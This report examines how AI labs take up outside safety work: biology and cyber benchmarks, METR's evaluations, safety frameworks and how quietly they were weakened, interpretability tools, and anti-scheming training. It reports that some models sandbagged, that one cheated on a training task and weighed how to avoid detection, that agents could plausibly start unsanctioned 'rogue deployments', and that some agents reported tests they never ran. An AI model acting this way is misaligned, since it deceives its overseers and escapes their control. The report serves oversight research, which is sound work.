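The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) covers more subjects but is less practical. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and consultants first worked out how attackers might use AI, then wrote questions about knowledge close to the dangerous material. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The team removed sensitive information so that the test would not help an attacker.

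Each WMDP question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Grok 4 scored between 79% and 88% on the three subjects. Ho and Berg's comparison of public biology tests, which includes human scores for WMDP's biology questions, shows that AI models were clearly ahead of experts by mid-2025.

Li and colleagues warned that WMDP is more useful for ruling out danger than for proving it. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to put that knowledge together. Once models score around 90%, the test can no longer help rule out danger.

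WMDP's designers also wanted developers to practise unlearning, which means changing a model so that it loses dangerous knowledge but keeps its general abilities. Academic researchers still use the benchmark to study unlearning. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), for example, tests an unlearning method on a small public model. xAI uses WMDP only to measure dangerous knowledge. Its reports describe training the model to refuse dangerous requests and filtering those requests, but not removing the knowledge.

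That is a partial adoption, though xAI may have had good reasons for it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning can harm legitimate users, especially in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need much the same knowledge. One of WMDP's many coauthors worked at xAI, which may have made the company more likely to use the test.

### METR's research-engineering tasks

METR's tasks require a model to do software or AI research work, such as making a training program run faster. METR used two of its best-known task sets, RE-Bench and HCAST, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). That paper measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, so a model's result is a length of time instead of a percentage.

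For RE-Bench, METR had 61 human experts make 71 eight-hour attempts at seven open-ended problems. In late 2024, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents when both had eight hours, and about twice as high when both had 32.

Many of METR's tasks are now too easy for newer models. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find the limit of the model's abilities. It said it would need harder tasks to find that limit with testing alone. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread instructions and chose poor measures of success.

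By September, METR (2026) was relying mainly on information from Anthropic to assess Mythos 5.1. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR added a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, in which a model has to train a small language model quickly with limited resources.

That task was also an important part of the evidence for METR's (2026) conclusion that Mythos 5.2 was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR wrote the first draft of its summary, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. METR received no payment for the work.

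### Four labs' reports

The table gives examples of these tests in labs' release reports. xAI has since become SpaceXAI.

| Report | Outside test | Who ran it | Link to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini (2025) | VCT and WMDP | Google DeepMind | Unclear |
| xAI, Grok 4 (August 2025) | VCT and WMDP | xAI | Filters for biological and chemical weapons |
| OpenAI (2026) | VCT | OpenAI | Unclear |
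| Anthropic, Mythos 5 (June 2026) | VCT | Anthropic | Some support for existing weapons safeguards |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 (June 2026) | METR's tasks | METR | Supported Anthropic's finding on automated AI research |
| SpaceXAI, Grok 4.6 (2026) | VCT and WMDP | SpaceXAI | Below the company's own safety thresholds |

On this comparison's scale of adoption, VCT has clearly reached release testing. Several labs have run it, and Anthropic and xAI have reported it for more than one model. The evidence that any lab bases decisions on it is weaker.

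xAI provides the most direct link. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company explained that it had put filters on all its products because of Grok 4's strong biological abilities. It had measured those abilities with VCT, WMDP and BioLP-Bench, another published test. The same report names Inspect as the software for a hacking test, which is clearer evidence of a lab using Inspect than Anthropic's use of Petri.

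Anthropic gave VCT less weight. It wrote that Mythos 5's results on VCT and two other automated tests supported its safeguards but were "one indicator among several". It would have applied the same protections unless it found compelling evidence that the model didn't need them, so removing VCT probably wouldn't have changed the decision.

Outside tests may have helped xAI start reporting safety results. In June 2025, Ho and Berg knew of no published information on whether xAI had tested its models for biological risks. The next month, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any safety testing, which Fortune (2025) described as a break from industry standards. The model card, dated August 20, included three outside biology tests. Public criticism and an earlier promise to disclose risks probably gave xAI reasons to publish something. Having tests ready to run would have sped this up, but readers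 still got the results after Grok 4 was in use.

### Weak runs and partial scores

An outside test can give a misleading result if the lab running it doesn't draw out the model's full ability. Grok 4 scored 60% on VCT through xAI's service for developers and 71% in its web product. The report doesn't explain this 11-point gap, which is larger than the difference between many competing models.

Anthropic found that errors in its testing software had slightly lowered some of Claude Opus 4.8's earlier scores on its automated biology tests. It corrected the scores in the Mythos 5 system card and said the changes were too small to affect its conclusions. Another outside test, from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, required models to design RNA sequences. Anthropic's models did better on most measures when they had more time and could study earlier attempts, so a test that allowed only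 one quick attempt could have underestimated them.

The model may also hold back. Anthropic noticed that even the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 considered refusing or doing poor work on a small fraction of biology tasks. Anthropic concluded that this made little difference overall.

Scores are harder to compare when labs use only part of a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 279-question version of VCT in which 172 questions need images. Beam's developers used only the other 107, and xAI had also left out questions with images when it tested Grok 4. xAI compared Grok 4's result with the experts' 22.1% on the full test. This probably made little difference, since the Beam report gives an expert score of 21.1% on the text-only questions. But Grok 4's score can't be compared directly with Mythos 5's, because Anthropic used a version with images.

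### Thresholds and retired tests

The outside group supplies the questions and often the expert score used for comparison, but the lab decides what level of performance should trigger a safeguard. xAI's response to similar results seems to have changed. In 2025 it described Grok 4's VCT score as superhuman and linked its new filters to the model's biological abilities. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the same test in 2026, about three times the experts' average. According to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, this and the model's other results were below the company's safety thresholds and indicated "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor".

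SpaceXAI still filters requests about biological weapons. Its newer report describes extra filters on "some deployment surfaces", where the older one had "all product surfaces". The change in wording doesn't prove that fewer products have filters.

Anthropic also sets and revises its own thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological or chemical weapons. Such changes can be reasonable as labs learn more about a risk, but a test's designers have no control over them.

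Labs don't always drop a test when models score near the top. SpaceXAI still reports WMDP, although Grok 4.6 scored at least 85% in every subject and Ho and Berg considered the test largely saturated a year earlier. A different SecureBio test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic plans to retire that test, although Mythos 5 produced workable designs for only two of ten target pathogens.

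Anthropic had already said in June that the grading of that test left it unsure whether differences between models' scores reflected differences in real-world success. If that doubt is justified, retiring the test is reasonable and not an attempt to hide bad results. But SecureBio can't make Anthropic keep the test, even if the two disagree about its value.

### Why labs run the tests themselves

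Running a test in-house is usually simpler than giving outsiders access to an unreleased model. As Ho and Berg point out, delegating the work creates coordination problems, and labs have legitimate reasons to keep some details of biological tests secret. They add that labs have an incentive to test or report too little, since a worrying result can slow a release. Many of the details labs leave out, such as the range of possible scores, would do little to help an attacker.

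Public questions can also end up in a model's training data, and the model may memorize the answers. Anthropic was more confident in Dyno's tests partly because their sequences and objectives were unpublished. But a private test is harder for other researchers to check, and its owner has to trust any lab that receives the questions.

Anthropic has developed harder exercises with outside partners and relies on them more than on VCT. In one, six biologists each worked with an AI expert and Mythos 5 for 16 hours to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with plant-disease specialists. This result is better evidence than a score on written questions that the model can replace specialist knowledge.

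The exercise is also small and expensive. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had run a similar one with five biologists and Mythos 5.1, and that the specialist teams did slightly better. In the same report, Anthropic said it may skip some of its most laborious tests when a new model does not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its conclusion. A shared set of questions is much cheaper to rerun for every model, which is probably why VCT has remained in use.

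### METR's work inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined questions about internal AI use that a lab could not answer by running somebody else's test. It assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", which METR defines as a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission.

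Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning. The companies also supplied private information about how staff used AI, how the company monitored it and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which confidential facts it could publish. METR then wrote a public report that the companies had no right to veto.

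METR considered whether agents could start a rogue deployment, whether they might try, and whether existing safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down. It expected this to become easier for them within months.

A capability test alone could have helped with only the first of these questions. METR needed the companies' information about monitoring to judge the safeguards. It could also examine models that the companies might never release or describe in a system card. METR tied the assessment to a period of time instead of a product launch, and tentatively planned another for late 2026.

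The process still gave the companies considerable power. Any of them could withdraw without public notice before approving its information, and they could remove or anonymise confidential details. METR said that it depends on good relationships with companies and that it had a fairly high bar for contesting these removals. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solid enough nor important enough to the assessment. Companies also give METR model access and free usage for its other research, according to its website.

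These limits mean the report is not fully independent, though METR disclosed them in unusual detail. The report still differs from a test that a lab runs alone, because METR chose what to examine and could publish a conclusion that all four companies disliked.

METR can also question a company's reasoning. In May 2026, it published an outside review of Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research, a section of the company's risk report (METR, 2026). METR used confidential material and later updated the review to cover changes that Anthropic was expected to make. METR's summary of its Mythos 5.2 tests refers readers to another assessment, from November 2026, for a fuller view of AI research at Anthropic. That assessment drew on much more internal information than the tests did.

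### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

AVERI, the institute that Brundage founded to promote outside audits, wants this kind of access to become routine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check labs' safety and security claims and compare their practices with agreed standards. Auditors would look at the whole company, including its security, internal use of AI and decision-making. They might inspect a model's internals, read governance records and interview staff.

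The proposal has four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can provide:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as the minimum for advanced AI.
- Level 2 involves more confidential information, less trust in the company's statements and a broader view of its risks. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading labs.
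- Levels 3 and 4 would require auditors to verify much more for themselves. At the top level they could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither level is feasible yet.

Auditors would disclose their financial ties to labs and follow standard terms, so that a company couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. They would also choose their own measurements and withdraw a conclusion when the facts behind it changed. These rules address several problems with VCT scores, including the lab's control over running the test and interpreting the result.

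Audits would still require shared tests. Auditors need tools and standards, and Brundage and colleagues want many audit procedures to be automated and reproducible. The proposal's coauthors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work or influence if audits became normal. That interest doesn't make their criticism of current practice wrong, but it is relevant when judging how strongly they favour outside assessors.

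There is some evidence that outside access improves products before release. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which the British and American governments' AI testing bodies found safety problems that developers then fixed. Giving a lab a set of test questions to run itself is less likely to uncover such problems, because its staff may lack the knowledge or incentive to investigate a surprising result.

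Voluntary access is also limited to the companies that agree to it. Brundage and colleagues worry that labs willing to pay for scrutiny will be at a disadvantage if competitors refuse. xAI did not take part in METR's 2026 study, although it had already published its models' scores on VCT and WMDP.

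## Safety framework templates for AI labs

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company explains how it will recognise dangerous abilities in its models and what it will do about them. METR, then called ARC Evals, promoted the idea in September 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that month. By February 2025 twelve companies had one, and the EU and several American states have since based rules on them. But the companies wrote their own commitments, and when they changed existing ones, they usually weakened them.

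Here the outside group supplied a document instead of software. A lab can copy such a document's structure quickly, but keeping the promises in it may mean spending money or delaying a release.

### A threshold for hacking

Most frameworks rely on if-then commitments. The company names a level of ability that would be dangerous, describes tests that show whether a model has reached it, and promises certain safeguards if it has. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the point of view of an imaginary lab, applies this to hacking:

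1. The danger is a model that can carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself, for no more than it would cost to hire human experts.
2. A model reaches the threshold if it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Testers must first try to draw out its full ability.
3. Before developing such a model, the lab must have security that would stop most attackers from stealing it.
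4. Before releasing it to the public, the lab must check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities.

Suppose a lab gives a partly trained model 20 eight-hour challenges and it solves 11. The model has reached the threshold, so the lab should already have the stronger security in place, and if it doesn't, it has found out too late. METR's text therefore calls for quick tests at several points, including each time the lab doubles the effective computing power behind a model. METR also asks the lab to estimate when its models will reach the higher thresholds.

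### From ARC Evals to twelve companies

METR, then called ARC Evals, published its description of "Responsible Scaling Policies" on September 26, 2023, according to its *Updates*. Anthropic's policy of that name had taken effect a week earlier, but Anthropic's announcement credited ARC Evals with leading the development of the broader idea, so METR deserves much of the credit for the concept. Anthropic turned it into a company policy with its own safety levels and promises.

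Anthropic's policy was also the first example that other labs could copy. In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, the company wrote that it had wanted "to offer an example of a framework that others might draw inspiration from" (Anthropic, 2026, version history). OpenAI published a framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. In explaining a later rewrite of its policy, Anthropic (2026) cites both as evidence that the policy encouraged other labs.

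*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way a lab can encourage others to adopt a responsible practice. When people choose a job at Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei, its chief executive, asks them to tell the companies they turned down. According to Amodei, those companies then become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since labs compete hard for researchers, but Anthropic is judging its own influence.

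Governments probably mattered more for the later adopters. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks, and seven of the twelve, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, released their first versions in February 2025. By then METR was also cataloguing the frameworks' common elements, which made it easier to see what a new one usually contained.

### METR's example framework

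All twelve companies already had frameworks when METR released its example in 2025, so they could not have learned the basic form from it. METR based the text mainly on the EU's code of practice for AI developers and put it in the public domain. The November 2025 version also covers California's law and labels each passage as coming from the code, the law or neither.

The example includes several things that many labs' own frameworks lacked or left vague:

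- It requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, as well as tests for known dangers.
- It gives independent evaluators access to the most capable versions of a model, including its written reasoning and versions with minimal safeguards. There is an exception for models that are as safe as earlier ones or safer.
- It assigns responsibility for each part of managing risk.
- It includes risk reports on models the company uses internally and a list of changes to the framework.

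METR warned that the framework's safeguards might not be sufficient, and by November it had added that it did not believe the framework reduced risks to acceptable levels. Some passages are placeholders for the company to fill in. The document is therefore closer to a guide to compliance than to a statement of what METR thinks labs should do.

It is hard to tell how much labs have used the example. A lab's framework may resemble it only because both follow the same EU code. Each lab also maintains its own framework and can rewrite it without asking METR.

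### The December 2025 scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study done at the organisation SaferAI, compares all twelve companies' documents with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each company on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how the company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and makes decisions about them. It gives quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

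Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Seven companies scored zero on internal audits. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development.

These scores, which have a median of 18%, measure how much each company promised in writing rather than how safe it is, and what a company does may differ from what it promised. The standard is also demanding for a young industry, and several of the researchers had helped write the risk management proposal it is based on.

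A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was largest for governance, where this combination would have scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. Labs could have improved a great deal by copying promises their competitors had already published. Since they had not, a better template would probably not have been enough without some other reason to adopt it.

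### Changes the companies did not announce

In *Silent Revision* (2026), Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute examined what happened to commitments when companies updated their frameworks. Zhu collected 43 framework texts, including some that companies had replaced without changing the version number, and traced 710 commitments across twelve updates by seven companies. A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, who had to act, how strong the obligation was or what would follow.

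Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments. If these count as changes, the share falls to about 48%.

Zhu then checked whether a reader could learn about each change from the company's own account of the update:

| Company | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Company's account |
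|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Not release a high-risk model | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk enough | Stated the change |
| Microsoft | Discuss improvements every six months | Discuss them at least every twelve months | Mentioned "adjusting" the schedule |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold gave a doubling of AI progress as an example | Threshold had no number | Described its definitions as "sharpened" |
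| OpenAI | Continue to enable outside research and government access | Use outside evaluators at its discretion | Did not mention the change |
| xAI | Keep a model's dishonesty rate below half on a named test | Apply a general standard of acceptable risk | Gave no account |

Eight of the twelve updates came with an account of what had changed. Across these eight, companies did not clearly state 252 of 392 material changes (64%). This strict count includes changes that companies described only vaguely, as Microsoft did. For 118 changes (30%), the company did not mention even the general type of commitment involved.

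Companies gave no clear announcement for 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones. They left both kinds of change entirely unmentioned at nearly the same rate, so the gap seems to come mostly from vaguer descriptions of weakened commitments. The study does not establish why, though the people who write these accounts may simply be more interested in what they have added.

No second person coded the changes independently. Zhu designed the rules and settled the disputes, and Anthropic's Claude models did much of the initial coding and all the repeat checks. The models' codes mostly matched on whether a commitment had become weaker, but matched less often on whether a vague announcement was clear enough. The finding that commitments weakened is therefore more reliable than the exact share that went unannounced.

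Zhu recommends that companies list every material change and its direction. A redline, a copy of the document with all edits marked, would at least make each change visible. Anthropic published redlines for five of its eight updates. Zhu traced one of those five, and its redline showed all five material changes, while the written summaries left two unclear. Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, version 3.0.

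### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter requirements for more capable models. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not meet the requirements for a model's level. The promise changed considerably over the next three years:

- Version 2.0 (October 2024) dealt with a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready. Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Two senior officials could approve quicker measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account.
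- Version 2.2 (May 2025) still contained a promise to pause training in one situation. This applied if a model in training became as capable as one that required ASL-3 security and that security was not yet in place.
- Version 3.0 (February 2026) replaced this with a promise to delay a highly capable model if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. Anthropic could stop delaying once it no longer believed it had a significant lead.
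- Version 3.1 (April 2026) added that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy institute, called version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy its most significant update yet (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). One of Anthropic's three main reasons for the update was that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

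Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

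The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that labs' safety promises were worthless, because they saw little reason to expect competitors to keep such promises if Anthropic could not.

Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy, and it explained this change openly. Its reasons are also serious, especially the problem of unclear tests. But a promise to pause is meant to hold when pausing becomes difficult, and pressure from competitors was foreseeable. The critics are right that outsiders can rely much less on a promise that ends when a rival catches up.

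The policy had affected Anthropic's behaviour before this. Anthropic says the ASL-3 requirements led it to build better filters against questions about biological and chemical weapons, which it turned on in May 2025. This meets the highest grade of adoption, because the company tied a safeguard to a model's abilities. Anthropic could meet those requirements at a reasonable cost, but it expected the later ones to be far more expensive or impossible to meet.

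In version 3.0, Anthropic also committed to publishing risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in certain cases, and to setting non-binding public safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of these goals in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its weapons filters. The system was meant to match everyone in Anthropic's public bug-hunting programme combined.

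In November 2026 Anthropic reached its policy's threshold for the automation of AI research, which applies when AI is a major reason that the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Under the policy, Anthropic plans closer monitoring, security research and tests of its models' behaviour. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

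METR had considered the same question days earlier in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of two. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. METR could publish its disagreement, but Anthropic decided what the threshold meant and when the company had reached it.

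Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It delayed its next model by six weeks to improve safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Amodei said the company might wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

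The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without a binding promise. But its length depends on whether the company is satisfied with its own progress, which outsiders cannot easily predict or check.

### The EU code and state laws

Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but they now have some legal force. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to maintain a framework and review it at least once a year. Signatories must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days and explain how and why the framework changed.

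The code leaves much of the content to the company, as METR's example shows. The code requires a company to examine four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. The company must also define levels of risk, including at least one beyond what its models can currently do. But the code does not prescribe the eight-hour hacking threshold in METR's example or the safeguards that go with it, and METR told developers they could choose others.

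California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use internally. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation.

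California's rules on Global Privacy Control specify what a company must do when it receives a signal, whereas SB 53 mainly holds a company to promises it wrote itself. SB 53's approach could encourage companies to promise less, but Zhu's data do not show this so far. Before the law took effect, 78% of changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% afterwards. The share of changes that companies did not clearly announce rose from 60% to 67%, but there were too few updates to conclude that the law caused either difference.

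New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Lehane (2026) explains in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that Illinois also requires independent checks of important disclosures. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants states to adopt matching rules and warns against adding many further requirements. OpenAI would have to follow those rules, so it has an interest in keeping them uniform and limited.

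Some labs now keep separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes its Preparedness Framework as the basis for its internal practices and its Frontier Governance Framework as a public document about legal duties. Anthropic has a similar compliance document. When it revised its main policy to version 3.0, it moved some commitments on security audits to that document without mentioning the move in its account of the revision, so a reader who checked only the main policy would think the commitments had been dropped.

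OpenAI has also helped found the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia plans to turn international standards and existing frameworks into specific criteria that outside assessors can check. That could make vague commitments easier to enforce, if the criteria are demanding and companies have to meet them. Because it helped found Appia, OpenAI has some influence over how demanding the criteria are.

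The United States still had no federal law of this kind in July 2026. Lehane reported, however, that members of both parties had put forward proposals in both chambers of Congress. In November Amodei published an early outline for such a law, which included required risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of AI development.

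## Interpretability tools and alignment training that need access to the model

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside an AI model to explain its behaviour. Alignment training changes a model so that it behaves as its developers intend. Outside groups can do both on open models, whose parameters anyone can download, but need the lab's permission to do either on a closed one. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have released interpretability tools through Neuronpedia, an outside website. In 2025 Apollo Research helped OpenAI train two models against deceptive behaviour. When they announced the study, neither organisation said that the training would be used in OpenAI's products.

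An outside test such as VCT needs only the model's answers. An interpretability tool has to read the model's activations, the numbers the model calculates while producing an answer, so somebody has to connect the tool to the software that runs the model. A training method changes the model's parameters, has to work alongside the rest of the lab's training, and can make the product worse if it goes wrong.

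### Tracing an answer through a model

TransformerLens is free software that loads an open model and lets a researcher record, change or remove its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it runs. Activations are hard to interpret directly, so researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break them down into features, which are patterns that often correspond to something people can recognise, such as a place or a tone of voice.

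On Neuronpedia, people can look up a model's features, see which texts activate them, and turn them up or down. Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia, made the site's code and four terabytes of data public in March 2025, as Lin (2025) announced in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*.

Two months later Anthropic released software that connects features into a graph of how a model reached an answer. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a small model completes the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is":

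1. The researcher enters the sentence on Neuronpedia, and the model predicts "Austin".
2. The software calculates which features were active and how much each one contributed to later features and to the answer.
3. In the graph, the word "Dallas" activates a feature for Texas. This combines with a feature for capital cities to make "Austin" more likely.
4. The researcher turns the Texas feature down and runs the model again. If "Austin" becomes much less likely, the model was probably using that feature to reach its answer.

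A safety researcher could use the same method to investigate why a model lied about its work. Anthropic says the graphs show only part of what happens inside the model, so a harmless-looking graph does not prove that nothing is wrong.

### The gap in scale and software

Anthropic demonstrated this software on two open models with fewer than three billion parameters each. The largest models now have more than a trillion. Small models are popular partly because studying them takes little computing power. In Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*, Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic pointed out that people can do interpretability research on open models without much of it. But a method that works on a small model may be too slow for one hundreds of times larger, or may miss behaviour that only larger models have.

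*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes what Goodfire, an interpretability company, needed in order to study Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. To train a sparse autoencoder, Goodfire wanted activations for three billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Three billion tokens is about half the length of English Wikipedia. At 100 tokens a second, collecting the activations would have taken about a year.

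Software designed to run large models quickly uses shortcuts that make activations harder to collect. It merges text from different users into one batch, cuts long documents into pieces and spreads the model over several processors. Goodfire had to modify the software to copy out the activations without slowing the model down, and then match each one to its piece of text. On ten machines with eight processors each, the job took six hours and produced about 33 terabytes of data.

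Goodfire's results mean that size alone no longer prevents outsiders from studying the largest open models, although few charities or university groups have 80 suitable processors available.

Supporting new models takes continual work too. Until 2026, TransformerLens's developers had to rebuild each type of model inside their own software. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, acknowledges that support fell behind the field and that requests for particular models kept accumulating. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, instead connects to a model's original code through an adapter. It supports 48 types of model, up from about two dozen families at the previous major release. At launch, it couldn't yet split a model across several processors, which the largest models require. Larson had become the main maintainer only that February, after the previous one needed to step back.

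Neuronpedia released a faster alternative, interp-engine, in August. Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing: interp-engine* that it processed text more than 40 times as fast as a standard research library on one large open model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It can read or change activations at 34 points in a model, whereas the popular software it builds on normally gives access to only one kind of activation. Lin's team compared its results with those of other tools on more than 50 models and found errors in some of those tools.

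These improvements help outsiders only with open models. The lab itself would have to write the adapter to use TransformerLens on a closed model with an unpublished design, and it may already have its own tool.

### Labs' releases and their internal tools

Labs have used Neuronpedia to share their interpretability work. Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, and Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* directed people to Neuronpedia to try them without writing code. A second version, for Gemma 3, came out in December 2025 and is also on Neuronpedia.

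Anthropic's circuit-tracing release combined work from several organisations. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), two participants in its fellowship programme wrote the software, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia. The graphs for Gemma relied on components from Google's Gemma Scope project. In January 2026, Neuronpedia reported that outside developers had since helped extend the software to many more open models.

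This arrangement helps outside researchers, who get methods that would be expensive for them to develop. It also helps the labs, because others can test and improve their methods without seeing their closed models. But publishing through an outside website is different from using an outside tool to decide whether a model is safe to release.

The main ideas in these tools have often come from the labs. In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool, as one of the core pieces of the company's interpretability infrastructure. Neel Nanda later left Anthropic and created TransformerLens. He wrote in the project's documentation, *Transformer Lens*, that Garcon had inspired its core features.

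Anthropic also developed a newer method, natural language autoencoders, which trains a Claude model to describe its own activations in words. It has used the method on models it was preparing for release, and Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* gives two examples. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the method indicated that the model was considering how to avoid detection. Anthropic then released the code, and Neuronpedia hosts versions for open models.

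Builders of outside tools hope to see them used this way, to find and fix a fault in a model's training. But in this case the lab had built the tool, could see the training data and had the authority to change it. An outsider with an equally good method would still need the lab to grant that access and authority.

Outside interpretability tools may influence labs less directly, through the people who learn to use them. A researcher who trained on TransformerLens and open models can bring those skills to a lab, but this doesn't give the tool's makers any say in what the lab does with its models.

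### Docent and agents' transcripts

Transluce's Docent needs less access than these tools because it works only on transcripts of what AI agents did and doesn't connect to a model's internals. A researcher can describe a behaviour in ordinary language, such as "the agent reported a test it never ran", and Docent uses an AI model to search a large set of transcripts for examples. A lab would still have to let Docent process transcripts that may contain private code or customers' data.

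Evaluators can use Docent as an add-on to Inspect, but that isn't evidence that a lab has adopted it. As with Inspect, a lab may prefer its own software.

Apollo's work with OpenAI shows the need for this kind of tool. In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, said six people had spent several full days reading models' reasoning to confirm suspected deception. They did it by hand because critics could have questioned an AI model's judgement. He would have automated the work if the researchers had had less need to convince sceptics.

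### Training models not to act covertly

Apollo and OpenAI wanted to know whether training could prevent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They did not think current models were capable of the most worrying forms of scheming, so they measured a simpler behaviour, covert action. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task.

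OpenAI supplied the training technique, deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written rules before it acts. It also did most of the training and provided the infrastructure. Apollo built training tasks and led the testing and analysis. The two organisations started from o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI had already released. Apollo could read the models' hidden reasoning for about six months, and Hobbhahn told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that no outside organisation had been able to do this before.

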